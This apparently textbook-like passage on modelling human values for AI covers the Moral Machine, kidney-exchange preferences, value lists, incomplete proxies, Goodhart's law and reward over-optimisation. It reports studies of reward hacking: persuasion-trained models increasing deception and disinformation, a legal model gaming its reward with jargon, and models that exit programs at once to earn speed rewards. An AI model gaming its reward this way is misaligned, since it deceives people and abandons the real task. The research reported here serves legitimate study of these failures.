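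Scientists could try to avoid this judgement by reporting how probable a hypothesis is and letting others decide whether to act on it. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90%, which takes the same kind of judgement. That reply is open to doubt, because a person can be 90% confident of something without accepting a further claim about probabilities. But researchers also make judgements long before they calculate a probability. The philosopher Heather Douglas, who revived Rudner's argument, used the example of pathologists examining liver tissue from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic pollutant. The pathologists disagreed about whether some borderline slides showed cancer. Counting those slides as cancer raises the chance that regulators will ban a harmless dose, while not counting them raises the chance that regulators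 will allow a harmful one.

Modellers face the same choice when they use data to decide which attributes to keep. Suppose the housing office studies its past decisions and finds that applicants in danger from a violent partner seem to have received higher priority. The result narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold, which means chance alone would produce a pattern this strong slightly more than one time in 20. If the office drops the attribute and danger did matter, families in danger will get no credit for it. If the office keeps it and the pattern was a coincidence, some other families will wait longer than they should. The data don't determine which mistake is worse. Nor do the customary thresholds, and Rudner quotes a statistics textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about them.

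This argument applies only to attributes that somebody has thought to test. Rudner put little weight on the older point that researchers' values affect which problems they study, because opponents could reply that this choice comes before the science. Choosing attributes for a model of values is more than a preliminary step, though it can look like one, because the attributes determine what the result means.

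### Claims with an evaluation inside them

In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Alexandrova calls an empirical claim about a cause or correlation "mixed" if the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a value judgement. An example is "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being." Psychologists measure well-being as a balance of pleasant over unpleasant emotions, as satisfaction with life, or as flourishing, which includes competence, relationships and a sense of meaning. A researcher who chooses one of these measures takes a position on what is good for people.

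The choice also rules out some findings in advance. A researcher who measures life satisfaction can't find that a constant complainer's life is going well, and one who measures emotions can't find that a tortured artist's life is going well, however warmly the artist endorses it. Better evidence wouldn't help, so this is a different problem from Rudner's.

The philosopher Ernest Nagel proposed a way to keep such judgements out of science. A psychologist would claim only that *if* well-being is life satisfaction, then long commutes are associated with less of it. Alexandrova replies that someone must still choose which definitions to study, since there are too many to study them all. Some traditions, for example, identify well-being with knowledge of God. Scientists couldn't leave the choice to philosophers either, because similar judgements recur throughout the research and because scientists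 learn about values from facts. Developmental psychologists came to see attachment as crucial to children's well-being partly because they knew how living in institutions affects orphans.

Nagel's proposal has a further drawback for anyone building a system that acts. A journal article can report three conditional findings side by side, but a program that allocates kidneys has to give each kidney to somebody, so its designers must choose one definition of priority. The evaluation enters when a modeller defines "priority" as a function of an attribute such as age, which is not evaluative by itself. The claim that one patient has higher priority than another is then a mixed claim.

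Alexandrova worries that researchers may impose a definition that the people they study have good reason to reject, or may fail to notice that they have made a value judgement. As an example of the second problem, she quotes a British Treasury economist who told a civil servant, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!" In a blog post, *Is Well-being a Number?*, she adds that the statistical testing of questionnaires can make this worse by turning the question of what well-being is into a technical one.

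### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine shows how many such judgements one study can involve. It is a website, launched in June 2016, that asks visitors what a driverless car should do when its brakes fail. Each session has 13 accidents, and in each one the car must either stay on course or swerve, killing one group or the other. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, analysed almost 40 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories. The accidents varied nine attributes:

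- humans or pets
- more or fewer characters
- young or old
- male or female
- fit or unfit
- high or low social status
- passengers or pedestrians
- crossing legally or illegally
- staying on course or swerving

The researchers chose these attributes themselves. A magazine feature, *A Study on Driverless-Car Ethics Offers a Troubling Look Into Our Values*, traces the idea to a 2015 meeting between Iyad Rahwan, a computer scientist, Azim Shariff, a psychologist, and Jean-François Bonnefon, a cognitive scientist. Rahwan's notes from the meeting mention the number of people on the road, the number in the car and the "odds of dying". The study left out the odds and treated every death as certain. Awad and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic but say they needed it to keep the project manageable. As a result, the researchers could not use the site to ask how much extra risk a passenger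 should bear to make a cyclist safer, a question that arises far more often for driverless cars than a choice between two certain deaths.

To vary what they called "social value", the researchers had to rank people before any visitor to the site did, with criminals and homeless people at the lowest level, ordinary men and women in the middle, and doctors, executives and pregnant women at the top. In a footnote to the paper's supplement, Awad and colleagues explain that the levels reflect widespread perceptions and that they themselves do not endorse valuing some humans above others. For this attribute, the published analysis compared only homeless people with executives. Researchers can reasonably study prejudices they don't share. But they did not ask visitors to choose between people of different races or religions, and most people would say that this was right for moral reasons. Some would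 leave out social status for the same reasons.

For each attribute, Awad and colleagues estimated how much it changed a character's chance of survival, averaging over the other features of the accident. The figure for age was 0.49, so when one side was young and the other old, visitors spared the young side roughly 75% of the time and the old side 25%. This could mean that everyone spares the young about three times in four. It could equally mean that 49% of visitors always spare the young and the other 51% ignore age and so spare the young half the time (0.49 + 0.51 × 0.5 ≈ 0.75). A policy of ignoring age would go against almost everyone's leanings in the first case but suit a small majority in the second.

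The researchers also had to decide which results to recommend to policymakers. They presented three strong preferences, for sparing humans, more lives and the young, as possible "building blocks" for machine ethics. They gave less prominence to weaker preferences for women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people. Even the preference for the young conflicts with a German government commission's 2017 rules, which prohibit any distinction based on personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues wrote that policymakers need not follow the public, but should be ready to explain themselves when a car kills a child. When asked about the prejudices in the data, Shariff said that "we shouldn't leave decisions completely in the hands of the demos". His answer is sensible, but it means that someone else must decide, using their own values, which of the visitors'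 preferences count.

### Adding an option to treat people equally

Visitors to the Moral Machine could not say that a car should ignore age or gender. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) tested whether this affected the results. It asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how driverless cars should choose between groups, with a separate question for each attribute. About half the participants had to favour one group, and their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's. The rest could also choose to treat the two groups equally, and for almost every attribute most of them did. On gender, 87.7% of those who had to favour one group chose to save women, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so.

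The wording may have favoured the third option, because the first two mentioned killing and the third did not. Bigman and Gray therefore ran a second study with 843 Americans, rewording the third option to say that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Large majorities still wanted cars to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). The main exception was that 53.1% preferred to spare people who were crossing legally. In a third study, 89.9% of 993 participants preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as how many people were at risk, to one that also considered personal features.

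The Moral Machine team replied in the same journal that people who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it themselves. If millions had done so, the estimate for age would have been close to zero. This is true, but the estimate can be well above zero even when a majority wants equal treatment. The team also objected that "treat equally" sounds attractive but "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which describes the same policy, does not. The wording clearly had some effect, since support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower on half of the questions in Bigman and Gray's second study than in their first.

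The team also had unpublished data from sliders that some visitors had used, after finishing their 13 accidents, to show how much each attribute should matter. They could put a slider in the middle to favour neither side. Of the people who saw the sliders, 585,531 (more than 99%) moved at least one. Each slider started from an estimate based on the visitor's own earlier choices, which may have influenced where people left it.

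| Response format | Age | Gender | Social status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine, two options | Strong preference for the young | Weak preference for women | Preference for executives over homeless people |
| Bigman and Gray, with an equal option | About 80% for equal treatment | 97.9% for equal treatment | 84.7% for ignoring it (second study) |
| Moral Machine sliders | Most common answers favour the young | Equality most common | Equality most common |

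Once people could say that status should not count, equality became the most common answer in both formats. The Moral Machine team accepts that visitors would probably be unhappy if a car acted on their original choices. The evidence on age remains mixed, and the samples differed as well as the questions. The team also suggests that people may not yet have settled views about such cases. If so, no format would reveal a true preference, and the researcher's choice of format would help create the result.

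Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if the site had made people choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might have revealed racial bias, but hardly anyone would conclude that the public wants racist cars. Forced choices can pick up reactions that people would reject as a policy, so researchers can't justify including an attribute just by showing that it affects people's choices.

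### Attributes suggested by the public

Rachel Freedman and colleagues gave the public more say over the attributes in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020). A kidney exchange arranges for patients' willing but incompatible donors to give to one another's patients. An algorithm looks for the combination of swaps that produces the most transplants. Often several combinations tie for the most, and the usual algorithms choose between them for no moral reason. Freedman and colleagues wanted to use people's values to break these ties.

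The researchers first asked people online which characteristics should and should not affect a patient's priority. They sorted the answers into categories and kept the three that people most often said should count: age, health-related behaviour and general health. They dropped less common suggestions, such as dependents and criminal records. To make the survey manageable, they then reduced each category to two options. Patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before they became ill, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission.

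This produced eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs. A second group of participants chose who should get a kidney in each pair, and the researchers used a Bradley–Terry model to turn these choices into scores. In their version, the probability of choosing a patient is that patient's score divided by the sum of the two patients' scores. The 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other illness scored 1, and a 70-year-old who was otherwise the same scored about 0.07. The model's predicted probability of choosing the younger patient is about 93% (1/1.07).

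This procedure gave the researchers' own views less influence over which attributes people considered than the Moral Machine did, but their judgement still affected the result. Participants had mentioned health-related behaviour, and the researchers represented it by drinking, though they could have chosen smoking or diet. The score for age reflects a gap of 40 years, so it is little guide to how people would choose between patients of 50 and 55. The algorithm uses the scores only when the number of transplants is equal. Many people would agree with that rule, but questions about a single kidney can't show whether participants would ever accept fewer transplants to help a patient they considered more deserving.

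### When age stands in for years of life

The participants may also have used age as a clue to how many years each patient would gain from a new kidney, which the survey left out. A 30-year-old will usually live longer with a new kidney than a 70-year-old. Suppose, as an extreme case, that people care only about years of life gained. Researchers show them ten pairs of patients, each with a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old, along with full medical notes. The younger patient would gain more years in nine of the pairs, so people choose the younger patient nine times and the older one once.

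The researchers' model records only age. When they fit the Bradley–Terry formula to these choices, a 30-year-old scores 2.2 points higher than a 60-year-old. The model correctly predicts nine choices out of ten, so the researchers might report that the public prefers to save the young.

| Patient | Age | Years gained | Model's choice | People's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 5 | Yes | No |
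| B | 60 | 15 | No | Yes |

The model gives the kidney to patient A, and ten years of life are lost. It has also turned a rule that treats the old and the young alike into one that favours people for being young, which nobody in the example wanted. Collecting more choices would not correct this, because it would only make the estimate of the 2.2-point gap more precise.

If the model also recorded years gained, the pairs in which the older patient would gain more could show that age had no weight of its own. The study of repeated kidney decisions described earlier included years of life gained but left out age. The Moral Machine's drawings don't separate age from years left to live, so nobody can tell how many visitors who spared a child over an old man favoured youth and how many favoured the person with more life ahead. The difference matters for policy because a rule that counted years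 would sometimes favour a healthy old woman over a young man with a fatal illness.

### Ready-made lists

Researchers can take a list of values from psychology instead of choosing attributes for each project. The most popular list comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who used surveys from many countries to identify ten basic values, such as security, benevolence and power. It has more evidence behind it than a list a programmer could write quickly, and it includes values, such as tradition and obedience, that a secular engineer might overlook.

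Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, call Schwartz's theory a good starting point but warn that it may exaggerate how universal values are and that it is too abstract to determine what anyone should do. In their example, a factory pollutes its region but brings jobs. One person defends it for the good of the community, and another opposes it for the same reason. A modeller who puts "the good of the community" on a list still has to decide whether it means wages or clean air, and that decision could matter more than the choice of list.

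Researchers who adapt Schwartz's list make further judgements. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework of Fundamental Values for Human-AI Alignment*, started with 58 specific values from his work and looked for others in 518 papers on AI alignment. They had a language model summarise the values in each paper, checked the summaries and added 11 values, including "customization" and "utility". Rating 69 values would have tired survey participants, so they merged similar ones, leaving 49. "Helpful", "true friendship" and "mature love" became the single statement that AI should provide support for others. That makes sense in a survey about software, but someone who values love and doesn't want it from a computer can't express both views.

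Shen and colleagues also turned the labels "choose own goals", "independence" and "freedom" into the statement that AI should make independent decisions. Language models tended to agree with it, and most of the 72 human participants did not. Shen and colleagues consider this a worrying sign that models may favour acting outside human control. But the labels come from a theory of what people want in their own lives, while the questions are about how machines should behave. A person who values her own freedom highly has a good reason to reject the statement, so the human answers don't show that people care little about freedom.

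The shortest list in wide use is Anthropic's "helpful, honest and harmless". The researchers who proposed it in 2021 said they chose the words partly because they were simple and memorable. The list has no separate entry for fairness, so anyone who wants to count it must treat unfairness as a kind of harm. The following year, Anthropic researchers collected human comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness to train an assistant. They did not collect comparisons of honesty because they expected other methods to work better for it.

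Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, offer a formal structure that communities can fill with their own values, rather than a fixed list. The structure is a diagram with a broad value such as fairness at the top, more specific versions below it, and conditions that a computer can check at the bottom. In *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (2024), they describe using this structure for uHelp, an app through which people ask others in their social network for help with everyday tasks. A group of single mothers took fairness to mean that nobody should ask for more help than she gives. That definition did not suit a second community, in which volunteers helped older people who could offer little in return. Fairness there meant sharing the work evenly among the volunteers.

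If the designers had kept the first definition, the app would have counted the older people as unfair, so letting each community define its own terms prevented a serious mistake. But even when the designers leave the definitions blank, whoever arranges the items can change how much a value counts without anyone's values changing. Osman and d'Inverno suggest rating the importance of each item from −1 to 1, and setting the importance of a broad value to the average of the items directly below it. Suppose fairness has two items below it, give and take (0.9) and an even workload (0.3), which gives it an importance of 0.6. If someone replaces "even workload" with "equal hours" and "equally hard tasks", each rated 0.3, the importance of fairness falls to 0.5. If they put the two new items under "even workload" instead, it stays at 0.6.

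### Nussbaum and Sen on fixing a list

Amartya Sen introduced the capability approach around 1980. It judges how well people's lives are going by what they are able to do and be, such as being well nourished or taking part in politics, rather than by their income or satisfaction. Anyone who applies it has to decide which capabilities matter. Sen and Martha Nussbaum both defend the approach, but they have debated whether theorists should write lists of the capabilities that matter at all.

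Nussbaum published a list of ten capabilities, including life, bodily health, bodily integrity, practical reason, play and control over one's environment. She argues that governments owe every citizen a minimum level of each. One of her reasons for using a list is that freedom in general is too vague a goal. It includes an industry's freedom to pollute and a man's freedom to harass women, and a theory of justice needs grounds for refusing to protect these. Another reason is that people adapt to deprivation. A woman who has never been allowed to go to school may not mention education when a researcher asks what she values, but the list still protects her interest in it.

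Sen accepts lists made for particular purposes, and he helped to develop the United Nations' Human Development Index, which has combined measures of health, education and income since 1990. He objects to a single, permanent list that theorists draw up without public discussion. He argues that the right list depends on its purpose, and that a society may learn through discussion that something it had ignored is important. Fixing the list in advance would leave less for people to decide through that discussion.

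Their positions are closer than this suggests, since Nussbaum regards her list as open to revision and expects each country to work out the details through its own political process. In practice, her approach puts the burden of argument on anyone who wants to drop an item, while Sen's puts it on anyone who wants to include one. For a system that allocates kidneys, Nussbaum's approach better protects patients whom nobody consulted, and Sen's better protects against whatever the person who wrote the list overlooked. Designers could combine the two by fixing a short list of considerations that the system must respect and letting the people affected add to it.

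### Making the choice well

Somebody has to choose the attributes, but some choices are better than others. In the example of the two kidney patients, if people care about years of life gained, then recording only age is a mistake by their own standards, and a modeller who knows some medicine can avoid it. This supports Alexandrova's point that knowing the facts can improve a value judgement. However, while medical knowledge can show how past drinking affects a patient's prospects, it cannot show whether a patient who damaged his own health should have a weaker claim to a kidney.

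Alexandrova proposes three rules for mixed claims. Researchers should uncover the value judgements in their methods, check whether the results hold when those judgements are disputed, and consult the relevant parties. The first rule has wide support. Rudner thought that objectivity required scientists to be precise about their value judgements. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, argue that no formal method can settle all the trade-offs in research, so researchers should recognise their choices explicitly. But researchers can disclose only the judgements they have noticed, and readers may not notice the disclosure. For example, the Moral Machine's statement on social value was in a footnote to its supplement, while the results appeared in news reports around the world.

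Checking results against other choices is more demanding. A modeller can fit the same data with different sets of attributes and report which conclusions survive. Nine attributes give 511 possible sets (2⁹ − 1), and a computer can easily test them all. If a patient comes first under nearly all of them, the choice of attributes hardly matters in her case. If her position swings from first to last, officials know that they are making a moral decision in choosing the attributes. But a modeller can work only with what somebody recorded. Awad and colleagues published their data, so anyone can repeat the analysis without gender or status, but nobody can use those data to find out what visitors would have done with a third button, because the site never offered one.

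Consulting the people affected can bring in attributes the researchers would have missed. In the 2019 WeBuildAI project, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers carry surplus food from shops to organisations that feed people. Staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations discussed what an algorithm should consider when deciding where a donation goes. The factors included travel time, poverty in the recipients' area and the time since an organisation's last delivery. Each participant then built a personal model, either by choosing between two recipients at a time or by writing rules, and picked the version that better matched their views.

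The participants' own values therefore shaped the model from an early stage, which removes much of the worry that the researchers imposed theirs. But participation doesn't guarantee a good list of factors, because participants forget objectives, as the business students did, and may propose attributes that are unfair to people who aren't taking part. Volunteers benefit from short journeys and recipients from frequent deliveries, so the factors they propose depend partly on who attends. The researchers also had to find data for each factor. They could measure poverty by neighbourhood, but a charity that serves poor families from an office in a prosperous district would then seem to need little help.

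## What happens to values that the model leaves out?

An incomplete list of attributes does limited harm while people use it only to describe what they value. Once a system acts on the list, it may sacrifice the missing attributes to improve the listed ones. Whether it does depends mainly on how the missing attributes are connected to the listed ones and on how strongly the system optimizes.

### A robot with an incomplete list

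*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about L attributes of the world. Her utility rises whenever any of them rises. She can't change the world herself, so she gives a robot a proxy utility function that includes only J of the attributes, where J is less than L. Raising any attribute uses up limited resources, and each attribute has a floor below which it can't fall. The robot changes the world gradually until the proxy is as high as it can be.

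Their first theorem is that if this process settles in a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its floor. To see why, suppose the robot has settled in a state where an omitted attribute is still above its floor. It could lower that attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. This would increase the proxy, so the state could not have been final. The robot lowers the omitted attribute because it can use the resources elsewhere, even if it has no hostility towards that attribute.

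A floor may be tolerable, so the second theorem concerns when the loss is serious. Its condition is that, for every level of utility, the set of possible states at least that good is compact. Loosely, this means that moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. If the condition holds, then however low a level of utility the person names, fully optimising any incomplete proxy that rises with its attributes brings her utility to that level or below, provided that an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. If the condition fails, a robot can fully optimise some incomplete proxy and still keep returning her to an acceptable level.

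The condition typically holds when returns diminish, meaning each further gain in one attribute matters less or requires giving up more of the others. It fails when attributes trade at a constant rate. If someone cares only about the total in her two bank accounts, a robot that maximises the first will empty the second into it, leaving her no worse off.

### A worked example

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a system that recommends posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. The example represents users' limited attention by requiring the squares of the four attributes to add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

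Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the system replaces a chronological feed that had high diversity and well-being. The system then raises revenue and engagement in equal steps by reducing diversity and well-being equally.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6.78 | 6.78 | 4 | 17.6 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
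| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

True utility first rises to 20, the highest total the constraint allows, because revenue and engagement had been short of resources. It then falls to 14.1, below where it started. The proxy rises throughout, so an engineer who watched only the proxy would see steady progress.

Small changes to the example remove the harm. If outside rules kept diversity and well-being at 4 or above, the other two attributes would each end at 5.83 and the total would be 19.7, higher than at the start. If the system had taken over a neglected site that scored 2 on everything, a final total of 14.1 would be a large improvement on the initial 8. Stopping the system or changing the proxy midway would have preserved the total of 20. The harm therefore depends on attributes that compete for resources, strong optimisation, a fixed proxy and low minimums for the attributes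 the proxy omits.

### When omission is harmless

An omitted attribute is fairly safe if it improves along with the included ones. A hospital judged only on survival still has a reason to keep its wards clean, because infections kill patients.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model a system that divides limited effort among several dimensions of quality, only some of which its developers evaluate. The others get less effort than the developers would want. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that employees similarly shift effort towards the tasks their employers can measure. Wang and Huang add that an unevaluated dimension can "free-ride" on effort the system spends on a related, evaluated one. This makes the shortfall smaller but removes it only if the two are perfectly correlated.

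In Wang and Huang's model, the system also partly shares its developers' goals, so it rarely abandons an unevaluated dimension. Suppose accuracy and tact matter equally, but the developers score only accuracy. Half of the system's motivation comes from the score and half from what the developers really want. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the system spends 80% of its effort on accuracy when 50% would be best. Total quality is then only about 5% below its maximum. The distortion that they prove is inevitable can therefore be small.

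### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law describes the general worry that a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces it to a remark about monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart, which Keith Hoskin reworded and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern made popular in the 1990s. The paper shows that the law can be true even when the target does no harm.

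They treat a proxy as the true goal plus an error, and optimisation as choosing among options with higher and higher proxy scores. Suppose the goal and the error are independent, both follow bell curves, and the goal has four times the variance of the error. Options that score above a very high threshold then average about 80% of that threshold on the true goal. Raising the threshold keeps improving results on the goal, even though the correlation between score and goal among the remaining options shrinks towards zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case "benign". *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an even simpler case, in which a score that is always too high by the same amount still ranks every option correctly.

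The problem is worse when the error has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a bell curve. The highest scores then come mostly from errors. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's constructed example, large errors also tend to occur where the goal is low, so pushing up the proxy drives the goal to its minimum. Competition for resources can create a similar link. For example, the recommender reaches its highest proxy score only by using up the attention that diversity and well-being need.

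### Measurements in real systems and trained models

Twitter's engagement-based ranking is a real counterpart to the recommender. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared it with a chronological feed in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. The ranking amplified emotionally charged posts that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm picked. When the researchers ranked posts by users' stated preferences instead, angry and hostile content decreased. But users may have seen more posts that agreed with them, so this proxy may also have left out a value.

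Reward models are also proxies, and when the pattern in the worked example occurs in training, researchers call it over-optimisation. They usually measure it by using a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They train a smaller reward model on the gold model's judgements, then optimise a language model against the smaller one. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), the smaller model's score almost always rises, while the gold score improves for a time and then often falls. This method measures the gap between the two scores precisely, but the gold model represents simpler preferences than a person's.

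In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied values that the training signal left out. They trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A separate model checked the messages for deception and other harms. The table shows the share of messages with each problem before and after training, for the version of training that also used the audience's comments.

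| Problem | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.91% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.69% → 29.87% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.70% → 7.23% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour on social media | 1.60% → 1.86% | 0.98% → 1.37% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

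Nine of the ten rates rose, although the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. Some of the increases were tiny, such as the one for Llama's sales pitches, which amounts to about three pitches across 1,024 test products. In the one exception, Llama became more engaging on social media while spreading less disinformation, so greater audience appeal didn't always come with less truthfulness.

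Other models have lost much more. The legal reasoning model in *Better Call Reward* (2026) learned to write longer answers with more citations and more legal jargon as its proxy reward rose. On 320 test questions, 141 answers went from right to wrong and 4 went from wrong to right.

Adding the missing value to the reward doesn't always protect it. In *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026), researchers rewarded language models for correct answers and, separately, for another quality such as brevity or speed. Correctness often collapsed during training. Models rewarded for brevity cut their solutions down to a bare guess, and those rewarded for speed wrote programs that exited at once. Brevity and speed were legitimate goals, but their rewards were much easier to earn than the reward for correctness.

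### Means mistaken for ends

A proxy can also reward something a person values only as a means to something else. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or she may be eating them for her health. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that in the second case an assistant should look for healthier ice cream. If it mistakes the means for the end, it will cook more vegetables instead.

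A three-state example shows how much harm a learned reward function can do when it rewards a means as well as an end. Suppose a system waits in a common state for 100 steps on average, passes through a means state that loses the person 1 point, reaches an end state that gains them 100, and goes back to waiting. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns the person 99 points, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the learned reward function gives the means state 5 points, a twentieth of what it gives the end. By that measure, the system earns 5 points per step if it stays in the means state forever, and only about 1 if it completes cycles. It therefore stays in the means state, where the person gets the worst possible result, losing a point at every step.

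A small mistake is disastrous in this example because the system can't reach the end often but can repeat the means without limit. Something similar happened in a 2018 experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to use a ladder on the way to a key, and an agent with a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder. Resisting a compulsion for one minute is an early step in treatment, and a cured patient stops coming. A therapist that earns reward each time a patient completes the early step might therefore keep repeating it and never move on.

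The usual way of learning rewards from comparisons makes this mistake more likely. People who compare two short clips of behaviour often prefer the one that seems likely to lead to a good outcome, but the learning method assumes that they judge only what each clip contains. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of single steps, the method learns how promising each state is rather than how good it is in itself. Their proof of severe harm covers only the three-state example, and they acknowledge that their exact definition of the mistake is probably too strict for real settings. A company would also notice a therapist that never cured anyone, though it might then have to fix such faults one by one.

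### How much a safe objective must contain

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make a broader claim. They consider objectives that score only outcomes, and not the actions that lead to them. The designer fixes the objective in advance, and a highly capable agent then learns everything about its environment and maximises that objective. They prove that a safe objective of this kind must contain at least a certain number of bits of information about what the designer wants:

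bits ≥ D / p

Here p is the highest chance that such an agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D is the gap between the safety level the designer requires and the level an agent with an arbitrary objective would deliver. The bound grows as p shrinks because the designer can't know which outcomes will be achievable, so the objective has to rank a great many of them correctly.

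The bound depends heavily on the numbers assumed. If the safety level is 0.5, an arbitrary objective delivers about 0.01 and p is one in a million, then D is 2.3 bits and the objective needs about 2.3 million bits, or roughly 290 kilobytes, which is less than many photographs. Marklund and colleagues expect the bound to be far larger in practice. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that specifying one outcome could take terabytes, and that the objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But D reaches terabytes only if safe outcomes are an extraordinarily small share of all outcomes.

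The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, but people judge similar outcomes similarly. An extended version sorts outcomes into groups of equal value, and the bound stays large if every group is hard to reach. But a broad group, such as "the power grid keeps running and nobody is hurt", might be easy to reach, which would make the bound much lower.

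The theorem doesn't directly cover most current systems, whose training ends before release and which do not explicitly maximise an objective afterwards. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether such systems are safe. They also prove that, under mild conditions, an agent given a proxy with very little information can still be more useful than no agent, if its designers limit how hard it optimises. Developers already do this when they stop training early or penalise a language model for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the recommender example, this would mean stopping midway.

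An agent can leave the world worse than it was at the start without causing a catastrophe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, give the example of a robot that knocks over a vase. They propose measuring how far an agent moves the world away from what would have happened without it and towards a state unrelated to human preferences. By this standard, a catastrophe undoes a large part of what people have built up.

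### Updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies, and the first is to let the person replace the proxy at regular intervals. Each proxy should include the attributes where extra resources add the most utility. At the start of the recommender example, a small unit of resources adds 0.25 to utility if it goes to revenue or engagement, but only 0.07 if it goes to diversity or well-being, so the designers' proxy is the right one. Midway, all four figures are 0.1, and the designers should switch the system off.

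To know when they have reached that point, the designers must judge at every stage how much diversity and well-being matter, although they left these out because they were hard to measure. The remedy suits a person who knows everything she values but can't convey it all at once, and helps less if she has forgotten an objective, as most of the business students had. The robot must also change things slowly enough for her to keep up, let her change its goal, and not waste resources. If it might destroy much of one attribute for a trivial gain in another, the only way to guarantee no loss is to switch it off immediately.

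Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated updating of the reward model with a small language model. In each of four rounds, they collected new comparisons of the language model's latest answers, retrained the reward model and optimised again. Over-optimisation tended to decrease, and keeping the comparisons from all earlier rounds helped most. The gains shrank after the third round for most methods, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth. A gold reward model made the comparisons in place of a person, so they were not affected by fatigue, forgetting or changes of mind. Updating would probably work less well with comparisons from real people.

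### Limiting impact

The second remedy is to stop the robot from affecting anything the proxy leaves out. If the proxy gives the attributes it includes the same value as the person does, every gain in the proxy is also a gain in true utility. A robot that took over the neglected site, where every attribute starts at 2, could raise true utility from 8 to 17.6 without changing diversity or well-being. But at the original starting point all the resources are in use, so the robot could do nothing and utility would stay at 17.6. Reaching 20 requires modestly reducing diversity and well-being, which the rule forbids.

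Combining the remedies solves this problem in theory. The person names two attributes at a time, one that badly needs resources and one that needs them least, and the robot holds the rest constant. It could first balance revenue against diversity, bringing both to 5, and then do the same with engagement and well-being. This reaches the optimum of 20, but only if the designers can include diversity and well-being in a proxy after all.

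A robot can't deliberately hold constant something nobody has told it about, so practical methods penalise large effects in general. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes one called attainable utility preservation, which penalises an action if it greatly changes how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals. Smashing a vase, for example, rules out any goal that needs the vase intact. Designers hope that actions that leave many other goals achievable will also preserve the values they forgot to include. The penalty discourages large improvements as well as large harms, so someone still has to decide how strong to make it.

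*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied language-model agents that were asked to do favours for one team, some of which could harm an absent team. A penalty for harming the absent team reduced the rate of harm among the risky favours from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also reduced the share of favours that agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the requesting teams' success rate fell by the same 7 percentage points. The researchers also tested automatic checks that alerted agents to errors their earlier changes had caused. The results suggest that this feedback can help agents keep granting favours while choosing safer ways to do so, though it works only for harms that somebody has written a check to detect.

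## Whose values does an approximation represent?

Models also omit values because nobody asked the people who hold them. The housing office never heard from families who couldn't read its form, and its scores didn't show that these families were missing. Smart and colleagues found that 91% of the alignment papers they audited named no particular group whose values count, even though a system trained on human judgements always reflects somebody's values.

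### Three decisions that come before the data

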